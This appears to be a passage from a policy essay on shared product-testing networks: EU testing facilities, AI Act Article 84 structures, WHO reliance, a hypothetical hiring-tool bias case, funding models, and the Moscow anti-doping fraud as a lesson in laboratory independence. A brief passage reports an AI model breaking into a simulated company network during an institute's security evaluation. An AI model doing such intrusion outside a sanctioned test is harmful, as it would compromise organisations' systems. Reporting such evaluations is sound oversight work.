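A company based in another member state is harder to reach. If the authority has made every reasonable effort to get the missing information itself, it can ask its counterpart there for it. The counterpart has 30 days to reply, and can refuse if the request is poorly argued or would seriously disrupt its own work. The authority that asked stays responsible for the case unless its counterpart agrees to take it over. If they can't agree on a language, each writes in its own and translates what it receives.

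An authority can use evidence from another member state's authority without further formalities, so a test done for Malta can support a case in Latvia. But if the company presents a favourable report from an accredited laboratory, the authority must take due account of it, and may then have to explain why it believes one accredited laboratory over another.

### Lithuania's radio laboratory and France's toy laboratory

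Article 21 of the regulation lets the Commission designate Union testing facilities, which test products for authorities across the EU. A facility can be a member state's public laboratory or one of the Commission's own. It must be accredited and may work only for public bodies. It also develops new methods and advises the authorities' network. It charges for its work, and the authorities can still use any other laboratory.

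Article 21 sets no deadline for a test and gives small countries no priority. The permitted customers include "other government or intergovernmental entities", with no stated limit on location. A regulator outside the EU might therefore be able to buy a test, but a facility wouldn't have to serve its request.

Three years later, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1267* (2022) set out the procedure for choosing facilities. The Commission first consults the network on which products need more testing capacity and what conditions a facility should meet. Public laboratories then apply through an open call, while the Commission can appoint its own laboratories directly. The Commission reviews each designation regularly and can withdraw it.

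The first two designations followed in April 2023, nearly four years after the EU adopted the regulation. In *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2023/733* (2023), the European Commission designated Lithuania's Communications Regulatory Authority for radio equipment and France's joint laboratory service, the Service Commun des Laboratoires, for toys. Both designations are due for review by April 2028. According to the Communications Regulatory Authority's *CRA laboratory designated as EU testing institution* (2023), the selection took six months and the Commission did not plan to designate a second facility for radio equipment. Like Luxembourg in the measles network, Lithuania is small for such a role, with fewer than three million people.

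The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/526* (2025) gave Lithuania's laboratory a second field, electromagnetic compatibility, which concerns whether devices disturb one another. The call for applications had also covered construction products and exhaust from mobile machinery, but the decision did not designate a laboratory for either.

It is hard to tell how much other countries use either facility. The Communications Regulatory Authority's *21 types of equipment and apparatus are withdrawn from the market* (2024) reports that in 2023 the laboratory tested 35 types of electrical and electronic apparatus for regulators or companies in other countries. This is weak evidence of early demand, because the designation at the time covered only radio equipment, which the regulator counts separately, and because the figure includes work for companies, which can't order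 tests from a Union testing facility. Better evidence of shared use is that the laboratory was due to test radios for a campaign by 12 EU countries in 2024.

In December 2025 the laboratory began offering tests of how much of a phone's radiation the body absorbs. Lithuania had never had such tests, so it could remove an unsafe phone only after a regulator abroad had reported it. In the Communications Regulatory Authority's *Electronic devices posing health risks will now face faster withdrawal* (2025), the head of the responsible division was still only expecting orders from other countries. It is even less clear how much foreign work the French toy laboratory does.

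Joint campaigns are a better example of what pooled testing can lead to. The European Commission's *Radio-controlled toys tested for signal interference* (2026) describes one in which authorities from 13 countries, including Cyprus, Luxembourg and Malta, supplied 88 toys for testing. The Commission doesn't name the laboratory, but it reports that 53 toys failed. By June 2026, it says, the authorities had banned sales of 22 products and asked companies to change seven, and investigations were continuing. A country too small to justify its own radio laboratory could therefore act on laboratory results.

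The Commission's figures for the different kinds of toy add up to 69 failures, not 53. There may be a good explanation, but a company fighting a ban would ask for it.

Such campaigns are small compared with the market. *European product act* (Ashton, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that authorities checked 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024. At that rate, a country of 400,000 people would check about 41 products a year across all product types.

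The Commission planned to propose a revision of the regulation in autumn 2026, before finishing its evaluation of the present version. The Product Compliance Institute's *Revision of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 on market surveillance and compliance of products* (2025) lists a lack of pooled expertise, weak knowledge of new technology and the availability of testing facilities among the problems the revision might address. One idea is to create an EU market surveillance authority, which industry groups support provided it doesn't take over all the national authorities' work. In its *Position paper on the European Product Act market surveillance*, Orgalim also asks the EU to explore more investment in testing facilities. A small country might gain more from an EU authority than from another laboratory, since the authority could also take on some of the investigations and court cases.

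### The same arrangement for AI, so far on paper

Article 84 of the EU's AI Act is a version of Article 21 for AI. Under it, the European Commission must designate one or more "Union AI testing support structures" to do the same three jobs: test on request, advise, and develop methods. According to Recital 152, their purpose is to support enforcement and strengthen the member states' capacities.

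Article 84 is in some ways better for a small authority than Article 21. It requires the Commission to designate a structure, while Article 21 only allows it to. It also lets a single authority ask for technical advice, which only the network can do under Article 21. That right could be as useful as the testing to the two technical staff in a small regulator, because they could ask whether a vendor's test makes sense without ordering a new one.

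But Article 84 takes only the list of tasks from Article 21, not its requirements that a facility be accredited and work only for public bodies. Until the Commission designates an AI testing structure, it is unclear whether one could also test for developers.

The non-profit Future of Life Institute's *Article 84* page gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the Commission's duty to designate a structure. The law sets no deadline for fulfilling that duty. The Commission does not appear to have designated any structure by early December 2026, and its own *Article 84* page sets out the duty without naming one. If designation takes as long for AI as it did for radio equipment and toys, counting from the Act's entry into force in August 2024, the first structure will arrive around 2028.

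The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, kept Article 84 as it was but changed which cases a national authority can decide. The Commission's AI Office now has sole responsibility for most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same developer, and for AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine. There are exceptions, including AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and courts.

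If the pensions chatbot's country were in the EU, its own regulator would handle the case, because a local firm built the chatbot on another company's model. If the American developer had instead sold its own chatbot to the insurance office, the AI Office would supervise the developer. The national authority could then send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the AI Office would say within four months whether it intended to act. A small country would not have to deal with one of the largest AI companies alone, but pensioners could keep getting wrong answers while it waited for the reply.

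Many countries also lack an authority that could make such a request. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their market surveillance authorities and their notifying authorities, which approve the bodies that certify AI systems. According to the Future of Life Institute, nine of the 27 had named both by 17 June 2026, 12 had named one or had only proposals, and six had named neither. Those figures are now half a year old, and the number that have named both is probably higher, since Poland and Germany had bills before parliament.

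Cyprus and Malta were among the nine countries that had named an authority, while France and Germany were not, so small size evidently did not prevent a country from naming one. An earlier European Commission list, *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, showed contact points for only eight countries, three of them still awaiting a final national decision. Lithuania's contact point is the Communications Regulatory Authority, which already knows how to run a laboratory for other countries, though not one for AI.

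The EU's four Testing and Experimentation Facilities are large AI test sites whose name is easily confused with "AI testing support structure". They help developers try out products in agriculture, health care, manufacturing and cities, and the European Commission puts their total funding at more than €220 million. They can support regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests a product under an authority's supervision, but their customers are technology providers. Their equipment and staff could help an AI testing support structure. But a site that had helped a company prepare a product for sale should not then test that product for an authority, and none of the four specializes in hiring or social benefits.

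### How drug regulators use somebody else's assessment

Most small jurisdictions outside the EU can't count on a shared law that lets them use each other's evidence. Drug regulators get around this through reliance, in which a regulator uses another body's assessment but makes its own decision. One well-established example is the World Health Organization (WHO) collaborative registration procedure, which began in 2012 with medicines that WHO had already assessed for its prequalification programme.

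A manufacturer applies to a participating country and agrees to let the country's regulator see WHO's full assessment and inspection reports. The regulator receives them under a confidentiality agreement. Its staff check that the medicine is the same one, made in the same factory to the same specifications, and review local matters such as the label. The regulator aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the manufacturer, and can still refuse. After registration, the manufacturer has to keep the product consistent with the version WHO assessed and report changes.

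Dozens of national regulators have joined, and they have registered hundreds of products this way. Ordinary registration in many of these countries has often taken a year or more, so a decision in 90 days can save most of that time. This comparison overstates the time saved a little, because a medicine that has already passed WHO's review would probably have moved through ordinary registration faster than most.

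An AI regulator could copy most of this. The most useful part to copy is giving the national regulator the full reports and not just a certificate, so its staff can see what worried the assessors. Checking that the product is the same as the one tested would be much harder. A medicine's factory and formula seldom change during a 90-day review, but the pensions chatbot could change several times in that period. Ninety days is also longer than the eight weeks the regulator has. Relying on the shared result would work only if the firm had to keep the tested version in service or report each change before making it.

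The country would also need a short law. It must let the regulator demand access on behalf of a foreign laboratory and send the laboratory confidential material without breaking national secrecy rules. It should also let the regulator base a decision on the laboratory's report, as long as the regulator gives its own reasons. Without this last rule, a company could argue that an unaccountable foreign body had really made the decision.

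### A complaint about a hiring tool

Suppose that in March 2028 the AI authority of an EU member state with 500,000 people receives a complaint from a woman who applied for three jobs at a hotel group and never got an interview. The group uses an AI tool to rank applicants. She had spent two years at home with a child, and suspects that the tool ranks people lower for gaps in their careers. Suppose also that the Commission has designated an AI testing support structure by then.

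The authority must first check that it has jurisdiction over the case. It does here, because the tool's maker, a firm in another member state, rented the model from another developer. If the maker had also developed the model, the AI Office in Brussels would handle the case against it, because hiring is not among the exceptions to the Office's sole responsibility.

The authority then has to check when the tool went on sale. The Act treats hiring tools as high-risk, but its requirements for them apply only from 2 December 2027. A tool already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, but if it is meant for public authorities, it must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. The authority should therefore ask for the release history before it pays for a test. A firm that has replaced the underlying model since December 2027 would find it hard to argue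 that nothing significant has changed, but one that has only corrected a few errors might succeed.

If the tool is too old, a complaint may still be possible under discrimination law, which applies whatever the tool's age. The national equality body may be able to take up the case. If it needs documents created under the Act for its work, the amended Act lets it obtain them through the AI authority.

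Next, the authority orders the hotel group to keep its records and the firm to provide its documentation and a test account with the version fixed. If the firm refuses, the authority asks its counterpart in the firm's country for help, which can take another 30 days. The authority also asks the laboratory to test whether a two-year break for childcare lowers an applicant's chance of reaching the shortlist under the hotel group's own settings.

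The laboratory writes 400 pairs of CVs in the national language. The two CVs in each pair are the same except that one has the break. Suppose the tool shortlists both CVs in 140 pairs, neither in 180, only the one without the break in 60, and only the one with it in 20. It then shortlists 200 of the 400 CVs without the break, or 50%, and 160 of the 400 with it, or 40%.

As with the British and American runs on GSM8K, only the pairs with different outcomes, 80 in this case, show which way the results lean. A split of 60 to 20 is (60 − 20)/√80, or about 4.5 standard errors from even, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The standard error of the ten-point difference is √(80 − 40²/400)/400, or 2.2 points, which gives a 95% range of about 6 to 14 points. The laboratory should also submit some CVs twice, unchanged, to measure how often the tool gives different results for the same CV.

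Invented CVs also avoid a legal problem, because a name or a career break on one reveals nothing about a real person. Testing for ethnic bias with real applications would require data on applicants' ethnicity. The amended Act lets firms process such data to detect bias, but only if no other party gets access to it. A firm could cite that condition to withhold the data from the laboratory, and the authority might spend months arguing about whether its own powers override it.

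The result still doesn't show that the tool disadvantages women in this country. To establish that, the authority needs the hotel group's own applications. Suppose 30% of the women who applied had a similar break, and 6% of the men. A ten-point penalty would then lower women's average chance of being shortlisted by 3 points and men's by 0.6. Among 150 women and 150 men, four or five women and about one man would lose a place on the shortlist. A court might well find that unfair, but if the authority announced that the tool cut women's chances by ten points, the claim would be wrong and the firm's lawyers would challenge it.

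The authority must also name the rule the firm broke. Makers of high-risk systems have to examine their data for possible bias and try to correct it. If the documentation shows that the firm never looked at career breaks, the test helps show why that mattered. If the firm did look and took reasonable steps, the case against it is weaker. The Act also allows measures against a system that complies with the rules but still endangers fundamental rights, though the authority would then have to prove the danger.

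| What the authority must show | What the laboratory's report must contain | Local evidence to add | How the case could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test covered the right product | Version, settings, dates and complete logs | The version and cut-off the hotel group used when she applied | The hotel group used an older version or a different cut-off |
| The break lowered the ranking | All the CV pairs, each result, the uncertainty and the repeat runs | Local recruiters' opinion of whether the CVs look real | Bad translations made the CVs with a break look odd |
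| Real applicants lost out | The size of the effect and its limits | Records of applicants and of how staff used the ranking | A manager read every application and ignored the ranking |
| The firm broke a rule | Whether the firm's own tests could have found the problem | The firm's documents and a legal analysis | The result is unfair, but the authority can't name a breach |
| The findings are reliable | Methods, accreditation, other clients and a named expert | The authority's own reasons and its answer to the firm's objections | The authority copied a report that it can't explain |

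The firm then gets at least 10 working days to respond, and will probably ask for the CVs. The laboratory may want to keep them private so it can reuse them, but a firm can hardly answer a finding about 400 pairs of CVs it hasn't seen, and a court may not accept the finding. It would be safer to hand over the CVs from this case and write new ones for the next.

If the authority still thinks the firm broke the rules, it orders the firm to correct the tool by a set date, and can restrict or ban the tool if the firm does not. National law may let the authority reclaim the cost of the test. The firm can go to court, where an expert witness will have to explain why 80 pairs matter more than the other 320. Neither Article 21 nor Article 84 lists giving evidence in court among the laboratory's tasks, so the authority should get a written promise that the laboratory will provide this witness when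 it orders the test.

The firm would have good reason to contest the finding strongly, even over a market of 500,000 people. Once one member state's authority finds a product non-compliant, the others must presume the same unless one of them reaches the opposite conclusion through its own investigation. An authority that doubts the result will want a second test. If the EU has only one AI testing support structure, the authority may have to look elsewhere for a laboratory that didn't write the first 400 pairs.

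## Who pays for the network, and who can put pressure on it

A second laboratory to check those 400 pairs of CVs would cost money even in years when nobody needed it. Most of a testing centre's costs are fixed like this, so a funder has to promise the money in advance, and may later want something in return or stop paying.

### Four ways to pay

Relying on one large donor is the quickest way to start, because the network doesn't have to wait for a dozen parliaments to approve funding. The United States supported the measles network from its beginning, recently with about $8 million a year. Members received free test kits, training and blind tests, which suited the poorest countries well until the United States withdrew its support.

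Member contributions spread the cost, but governments have to agree on the shares and then pay them. The Caribbean Public Health Agency combines annual contributions from its member governments with grants from donors. WHO sets its members' dues mainly by ability to pay. The United States was assessed the maximum share, 22%, while the smallest and poorest states pay 0.001%, which is less than $10,000 a year, and still get a vote. When the United States left in January 2026, it owed about $260 million in dues for 2024 and 2025, and WHO had no way to make it pay. The other members had already agreed to raise dues by 20% and to cut the next two-year budget by about a fifth.

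A testing centre could charge the companies whose systems it tests. In the 2025 fiscal year, the US Food and Drug Administration charged about $4.3 million to review a new drug application with clinical data. The agency keeps the fee if it turns the drug down, so it doesn't lose the money by rejecting it. But it still has a subtler incentive to approve drugs, because it negotiates the fee programme and its review deadlines with industry every five years. Fees are also hard on small firms. If a testing centre with $10 million in costs did 200 tests a year and charged the same for each, the maker of the pensions chatbot would owe $50,000, possibly more than its profit on the contract. Firms that can choose their tester can also leave a strict one, as a manufacturer urged its customers to do when the College of American Pathologists graded glucose against true values. And fees may not cover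 all the costs, since even SADCAS, which charges the laboratories it accredits, needs grants for about 15% of its revenue.

The fourth way to pay is a common budget. The EU gives grants to its reference laboratories for food safety and animal health, so they don't have to bill Malta for advice. The European Commission approves the work programmes these grants pay for, which gives it a say in what the laboratories work on. The EU's AI Office started with €46.5 million, according to CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained*. Split evenly among the EU's 450 million people, that is about 10 cents each, or roughly €50,000 for a member state of 500,000, though the real shares depend mostly on national income. A common budget is very cheap for a small country, but it requires a union with a large budget of its own, and few regions have one. The AI Office's money also came out of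 existing budgets, which left less for other spending.

### The measles network loses its donor

In 2024, scientists who help run the measles network listed the need for more varied funding among its biggest challenges. On 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO, and the order also ended American funding for the network, according to CSIS's *A Quarter-Century of Disease Prevention Efforts at Risk*.

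Swissinfo's *WHO’s global lab network faces collapse without new funding*, a Bloomberg report from early 2025, describes the network as relying entirely on the $8 million. The United States paid another $5 million a year for WHO measles specialists in Geneva, the regional offices and affected countries. In March, CDC confirmed to NPR that the cuts resulted from the order to leave WHO. Michigan Public's *The Global Measles Laboratory is 'under severe threat of collapse'* (2025), which carries the NPR story, adds that CDC was still funding its own measles laboratories and providing essential supplies, but that the United States no longer helped support laboratories in other countries.

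The claim that the United States funded the network entirely needs some qualification. Divided among about 760 laboratories, $8 million is roughly $10,500 each, which would not pay one technician in a rich country. A WHO spokesperson told NPR that the budget was low because some laboratories in rich countries supply their own buildings and staff. The American money mattered most for coordination and other things that no single country would fund for everyone, and for laboratories whose governments could not pay.

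The United States also gave a lot of in-kind help. CDC's *Accelerating Measles and Rubella Testing in 120 Countries* reports that 18 workshops have trained 230 laboratory workers from 60 countries since 2022. A new donor could replace the money much faster than it could find people to teach those workshops.

On 29 May 2025 the WHO Foundation (2025), which raises private money to support WHO, launched an emergency appeal. News reports and fundraising pages from that year contain several different sums, which are easy to confuse:

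| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $8 million a year | The network's central costs, which the United States had paid |
| $5 million a year | WHO's measles specialists, which the United States had also paid for |
| $22 million a year | The whole network and WHO's global measles and rubella programme together |
| $3.6 million, once | The appeal's target, for the network's global functions, 22 high-risk African countries and 20 priority laboratories |
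| $2 million, once | The amount raised in 2025 |

The WHO Foundation's later fundraising page, *We support the Global Measles & Rubella Laboratory Network*, gives $22 million as the network's budget. According to the original appeal, that amount also covers the wider programme, so it does not contradict the $8 million figure. The two American contributions total $13 million, and the public figures do not account for the other $9 million.

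The ELMA Vaccines and Immunization Foundation offered to match other donations up to $2 million. If others had given that much, the appeal would have passed its target. ELMA gave $1 million and other donors gave about the same, so half of the matching money apparently went unused. The appeal raised 56% of its target, or a quarter of what the United States had paid every year.

Health Policy Watch reported in *Measles Vaccination, Disease Surveillance and Labs Hit Hardest by US Budget Cuts* that WHO's director-general had warned of an "imminent shutdown". According to the appeal, laboratories could start closing in 2025. There is no sign of large-scale closures. The WHO Foundation credits the donations with keeping testing, transport and coordination going without interruption, though as a fundraiser it has an interest in saying so. National governments also own most of the laboratories, and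 many could carry on for a while without the centre.

The best independent detail comes from West Africa. In *The African measles and rubella laboratory network*, Dosseh, Bwaka and Masresha (2025) found that the laboratories there were still operating in November 2025 but were short of money and test kits. Their figures stop at the end of 2024, before the cut, when the laboratories were already under strain. The laboratories received an average of 11,576 blood samples a year from 2014 to 2024, compared with 513 in the decade before, and about one in ten was never tested for measles. In an average year, only about 12 of the roughly 20 laboratories sent any samples for a confirmatory retest. By the end of 2024, 68% of the laboratories had only provisional accreditation.

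Few African governments were in a position to take over. ASLM's *Strengthening Laboratory Systems and Networks*, the report of an October 2025 meeting in Nairobi, includes a survey from February and March of that year. Only two of 16 countries could sustain their laboratory services for more than a year without extra funding, and about two-thirds had no contingency plan. The survey came from a group that works mainly on HIV and tuberculosis, but a health ministry that can't keep those laboratories open is unlikely to fund the measles laboratories.

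In late 2026 the network was still running on emergency donations, national budgets and any other money WHO could find. No donor appears to have taken over the $8 million. On 27 November WHO reported an estimated 72,000 measles deaths in 2025, the lowest number ever (Samantaroy, 2026, *Global Measles Vaccine Coverage Remains Fragile*). Meanwhile, the United States, Mexico and Bolivia had lost their measles elimination status. Both outcomes depend largely on vaccination, so they are weak evidence about the laboratories.

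The cut was probably a bad deal even for the donor. CSIS cites a study of a 2018–2019 outbreak in Washington State, where the public health response cost nearly $50,000 per case. At that rate, responding to 160 cases costs as much as running the whole network for a year, and the outbreak that began in West Texas had passed 400 cases by spring 2025. The donor's own interest protected the measles network's funding for 25 years, but the network then lost its money because of a quarrel about WHO. A large donor to an AI testing network could likewise stop paying even when paying is in its interest.

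### What twelve members would pay

Suppose an AI testing centre has fixed costs of $10 million a year and 12 members. If they share the cost equally, each pays about $833,000. If one leaves, the other 11 pay $909,000 each, an increase of 9%. If instead one rich member pays half and the others split the rest, the other 11 pay $455,000 each, but their bills double if the rich member leaves.

If the largest member pays a share s of the budget and leaves, the other members' bills rise by a fraction s / (1 − s), regardless of how many members there are.

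| Largest member's share | Each of the other 11 pays | After the largest member leaves | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-twelfth | $833,000 | $909,000 | 9% |
| 25% | $682,000 | $909,000 | 33% |
| 50% | $455,000 | $909,000 | 100% |
| 80% | $182,000 | $909,000 | 400% |

The final bill is the same in every row, so the smaller members are better off with a generous partner in the years before the break, but the sudden increase is a problem for them. A finance ministry that has budgeted $455,000 may not be able to find another $455,000 by January. If three more members leave for that reason, the remaining eight owe $1.25 million each, and some of them may leave too.

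A network can limit the damage from losing a member's funding by capping each member's share at 25%, requiring two years' notice, and building a reserve. Adding 5% to everyone's bill for five years would raise $2.5 million, enough to cover one year of a 25% member's dues. Given WHO's experience with American dues, a notice requirement offers less protection than it appears to, so the reserve should come first.

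Under equal shares, the smallest members pay the most per resident. For the country with the pensions chatbot, $833,000 is more than $2 per resident. If the 12 members have 20 million people in total and pay by population, that country owes only $200,000. If they split half the budget equally and half by population, it owes about $517,000. But charging small countries less makes the network more dependent on large ones, and the cap limits how much of the cost the members can shift to them.

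The country also has costs at home. Suppose it wants ten products tested a year, each in three rounds because the makers keep updating them. Caseworkers, paid $40 an hour, spend 50 hours writing 200 questions for each product and 20 hours marking the answers in each round. The centre also puts another 5,000 questions to the product automatically in each round, for about $160, the price worked out earlier for the chatbot.

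| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Equal share of the centre | $833,000 |
| One official to send out work and chase results | $80,000 |
| Caseworkers' time | $44,000 |
| Running the tests | $4,800 |
| Total | about $962,000 |

That is $96,000 per product, which is a lot for a benefits chatbot. If the country's share were based on population, the cost would fall to about $33,000 per product. The country could also save money by testing fewer products, but running fewer tests would account for hardly any of the saving, because test runs are only half a percent of the total.

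### What AI institutes cost, and what a test run costs

Published budgets for AI institutes are hard to compare. As of 2024, CFG lists £100 million for the UK institute, $10 million for the American one for 2024/25, C$50 million over five years for Canada's, and a 2022 set-up grant of S$50 million for the centre that became Singapore's institute. Dias's allocations for 2025, quoted at the start, include $82 million for the United States, eight times CFG's figure. The two figures probably cover different things.

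Dias's figure for Canada, $36.5 million, is very close to C$50 million, so it is almost certainly the five-year total. Canada's institute would then cost about $7 million a year, a little less than the measles network's centre did. A country of 400,000 people would pay about $18 per resident per year for the same budget. That is far below the $91 it would pay if the five-year total were an annual budget, but still nine times an equal share of the $10 million centre.

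A test run can cost very little by comparison. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168. At that price, a hundred runs would cost about $17,000, and the institute's 2025 allocation of $65 million would pay for nearly 390,000.

The $168 presumably covers only the model's own work. Before the first run, somebody had to design a convincing company network, remove any easy ways in, and check that a success was real. Even then, a set-up error gave the models more starting access than the institute had intended. Finding such errors takes experienced people, and 35 of them at $180,000 each, including overheads, would use $6.3 million of the illustrative centre's budget.

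Some tests cost far more to run, such as the $200,000 experiments on realistic scenarios, and the centre could charge members for unusually large jobs. But if it charged only for runs, a thousand a year at $168 each would cover less than 2% of its fixed costs. So members have to pay for the centre itself, much as a town pays for a fire station. Small countries still benefit from cheap runs, because they can repeat somebody else's test for almost nothing once they have the questions and the code.

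### How the Moscow laboratory hid positive results

A host government can put pressure on a laboratory without changing its budget, by dismissing the director, entering the building or sending in the security service. The anti-doping laboratory in Moscow is the best-documented case of what such pressure can lead to.

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) had accredited the laboratory and regularly sent it proficiency tests. In 2013 WADA threatened to suspend it over the reliability of its results, but let it keep working on condition that it improved. German television then broadcast allegations of organized doping in Russian athletics, and WADA set up a commission under its former president, Dick Pound.

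The commission reported in November 2015 that the laboratory's director, Grigory Rodchenkov, had ordered staff to destroy 1,417 samples shortly before WADA's inspectors arrived, although WADA had asked the laboratory to keep them. It also found that officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, were regularly present at the laboratory, and that the laboratory was not independent of the sports ministry. WADA suspended the laboratory the day after the report came out.

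Rodchenkov left for the United States and in May 2016 described a much larger scheme to The New York Times. WADA asked Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor who had served on Pound's commission, to investigate. McLaren's reports of July and December 2016 describe two methods.

The everyday method, which ran from at least late 2011 until August 2015, needed no tampering with bottles:

1. The laboratory screened a Russian athlete's urine and found signs of a banned drug.
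2. Before reporting anything to WADA, it told the sports ministry through an intermediary.
3. The deputy minister decided whether to protect the athlete.
4. If the answer was yes, the laboratory entered a negative result in WADA's database.

This would not work at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, where foreign experts worked inside the laboratory. At night, staff passed protected athletes' bottles through a hole in the wall into the next room. The FSB had found a way to open the supposedly tamper-proof caps. Staff replaced the urine with clean urine the athlete had provided months earlier, and added salt or water to match the measurements on the original form.

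McLaren had physical evidence as well as Rodchenkov's word. Experts found scratches inside the caps and, in some samples, more salt than a human body can produce. Two samples from female ice hockey players contained male DNA. McLaren concluded that more than 1,000 Russian athletes had taken part in the scheme or benefited from it. Proof against individuals was often weaker, and in 2018 the Court of Arbitration for Sport overturned the sanctions on 28 athletes. Russian officials denied that the state had run the scheme.

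Proficiency tests could have done little to stop the Moscow laboratory from hiding results, because they measure whether a laboratory can find a drug, and the laboratory had to find the drugs to know which results to hide. Accreditation visits were little better, since inspectors announced them and the laboratory could get rid of samples first. Journalists, whistleblowers and forensic experts exposed the fraud, and they needed evidence that the Russian authorities had failed to destroy.

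A copy of the laboratory's database later helped WADA detect tampering. A whistleblower gave WADA the copy in 2017. When Russia handed over the official version in January 2019, WADA compared the two and found that somebody had deleted or altered records, some only weeks before the handover.

### Institutes that answer to industry ministers

Most of the large AI institutes belong to departments that also want their country's AI industry to grow, though nobody has reported that an institute falsified a result. CFG lists the UK institute under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the American one under NIST, part of the Commerce Department, and the AI Office under the Commission's department for digital policy. It also says that the AI Office and Singapore's institute have to balance safety against goals such as innovation and AI adoption.

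Ministers have already changed the purpose of two of the institutes. In February 2025 the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, to focus it on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and weapons, and not on freedom of speech. The same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests, on using AI in public services. Both decisions may be sensible, but a member of a shared network that had relied on the institute for help with a benefits chatbot would have had reason to worry, because wrong pension advice is unlikely to count as a security risk.

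The American change went further. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI, whose new tasks included serving as industry's main contact in government for testing and guarding against what the department considers burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. If the small country's regulator wanted CAISI's help with a case against an American chatbot, it would be asking an agency instructed to resist some such cases.

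American participation in joint work fell and recovered within a year. The United States chaired the International Network when it began in November 2024. The following February, according to Reuters, the United States left the institute's technical staff out of its delegation to the AI summit in Paris. It took part in the Network's San Diego meeting that December and has stayed active since. A gap of a few months hardly matters for a network that writes guidance, but a regulator with eight weeks to decide on a product can't wait that long for a partner's policy to settle.

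A minister can also influence what an institute tests without changing any results. In September 2025 CAISI compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones, and reported that the DeepSeek models performed worse and were less secure. Lutnick presented this as evidence of American dominance in AI. The findings may well be right, and other institutes can check them because anyone can download the DeepSeek models. But a small country buying AI from both China and the United States would also want to know what a tester with no stake in either industry would have chosen to compare.

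### Protecting results from hosts and funders

Anti-doping laboratories already had a standard safeguard, the split sample. The collector divides an athlete's urine between bottles A and B, so that B can be tested if the athlete disputes the result from A. In Sochi the same people could reach both bottles, and they swapped both. A second sample protects against tampering by the host only if it is stored in another country.

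The AI equivalent is to send a copy of the questions, settings and logs to another member as soon as a test ends, with a checksum so that later changes can be detected. If the product is a downloadable model, that member can store the model too. If a company hosts the product, members can't store it, so two of them should test it in the same week from different countries. Storage would cost very little. Privacy law may stop some logs from leaving the country, but the checksum contains no personal data and can always be sent abroad.

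Retesting abroad is more likely to catch results falsified under pressure if members repeat tests where the host country or a big funder has something to gain. Suppose the centre does 200 tests a year, ten of them on products made by companies in the host country, and the host has it falsify four of those ten. If members repeat 20 tests picked at random from all 200, they have only about a 35% chance of including at least one false result. If they repeat five picked at random from the host's ten, the chance is about 98%. The measles network's rule of retesting 10% is better suited to catching honest mistakes, which can occur in any test.

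A duty to publish would have made Moscow's usual method harder, because the ministry made its choice after the first finding and before the official report. An AI centre could announce each test in a register before it starts, send the first results automatically to the country that ordered it, and publish a summary within, say, 90 days. Other members could then ask about any test that disappeared. The centre could still keep its test questions secret and delay publishing details of a dangerous flaw, as long as it recorded the reason and the new date.

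Fixed terms help a director refuse a minister. The members could appoint the director for a single six-year term and allow dismissal only for stated reasons and by a two-thirds vote, so that neither the host nor the largest funder could dismiss the director alone. In August 2025 the White House dismissed CDC's director, Susan Monarez, less than a month after she took office. She told senators that the health secretary had wanted her to approve vaccine recommendations in advance, which he denied. The other countries that depend on CDC's measles laboratory had no vote on her dismissal. However, a fixed term would not have kept the FSB out of the Moscow laboratory, and a director whose family lives in the host country may still give in to pressure.

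The strongest safeguard is a second host. The measles network prepares blood-test panels in Melbourne for its national laboratories, so a US government decision could not shut down every central function at once. If a second site added $2 million to the AI centre's costs, each of the 12 members would pay $1 million instead of $833,000. Each host could then test products from the other's companies, and either could take over urgent work if the other closed. The sites would need different main funders and separate agreements with developers, who can also apply pressure by withdrawing access.

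If the members can't afford a second site at first, they can rent one. An existing institute in another country could hold the copies, repeat the five tests and agree to take on urgent cases for a few months. Each repeated test would cost $20,000, mostly for staff time, and keeping the institute ready for urgent cases would cost $100,000 a year. Split among the 12 members, this comes to about $17,000 each.
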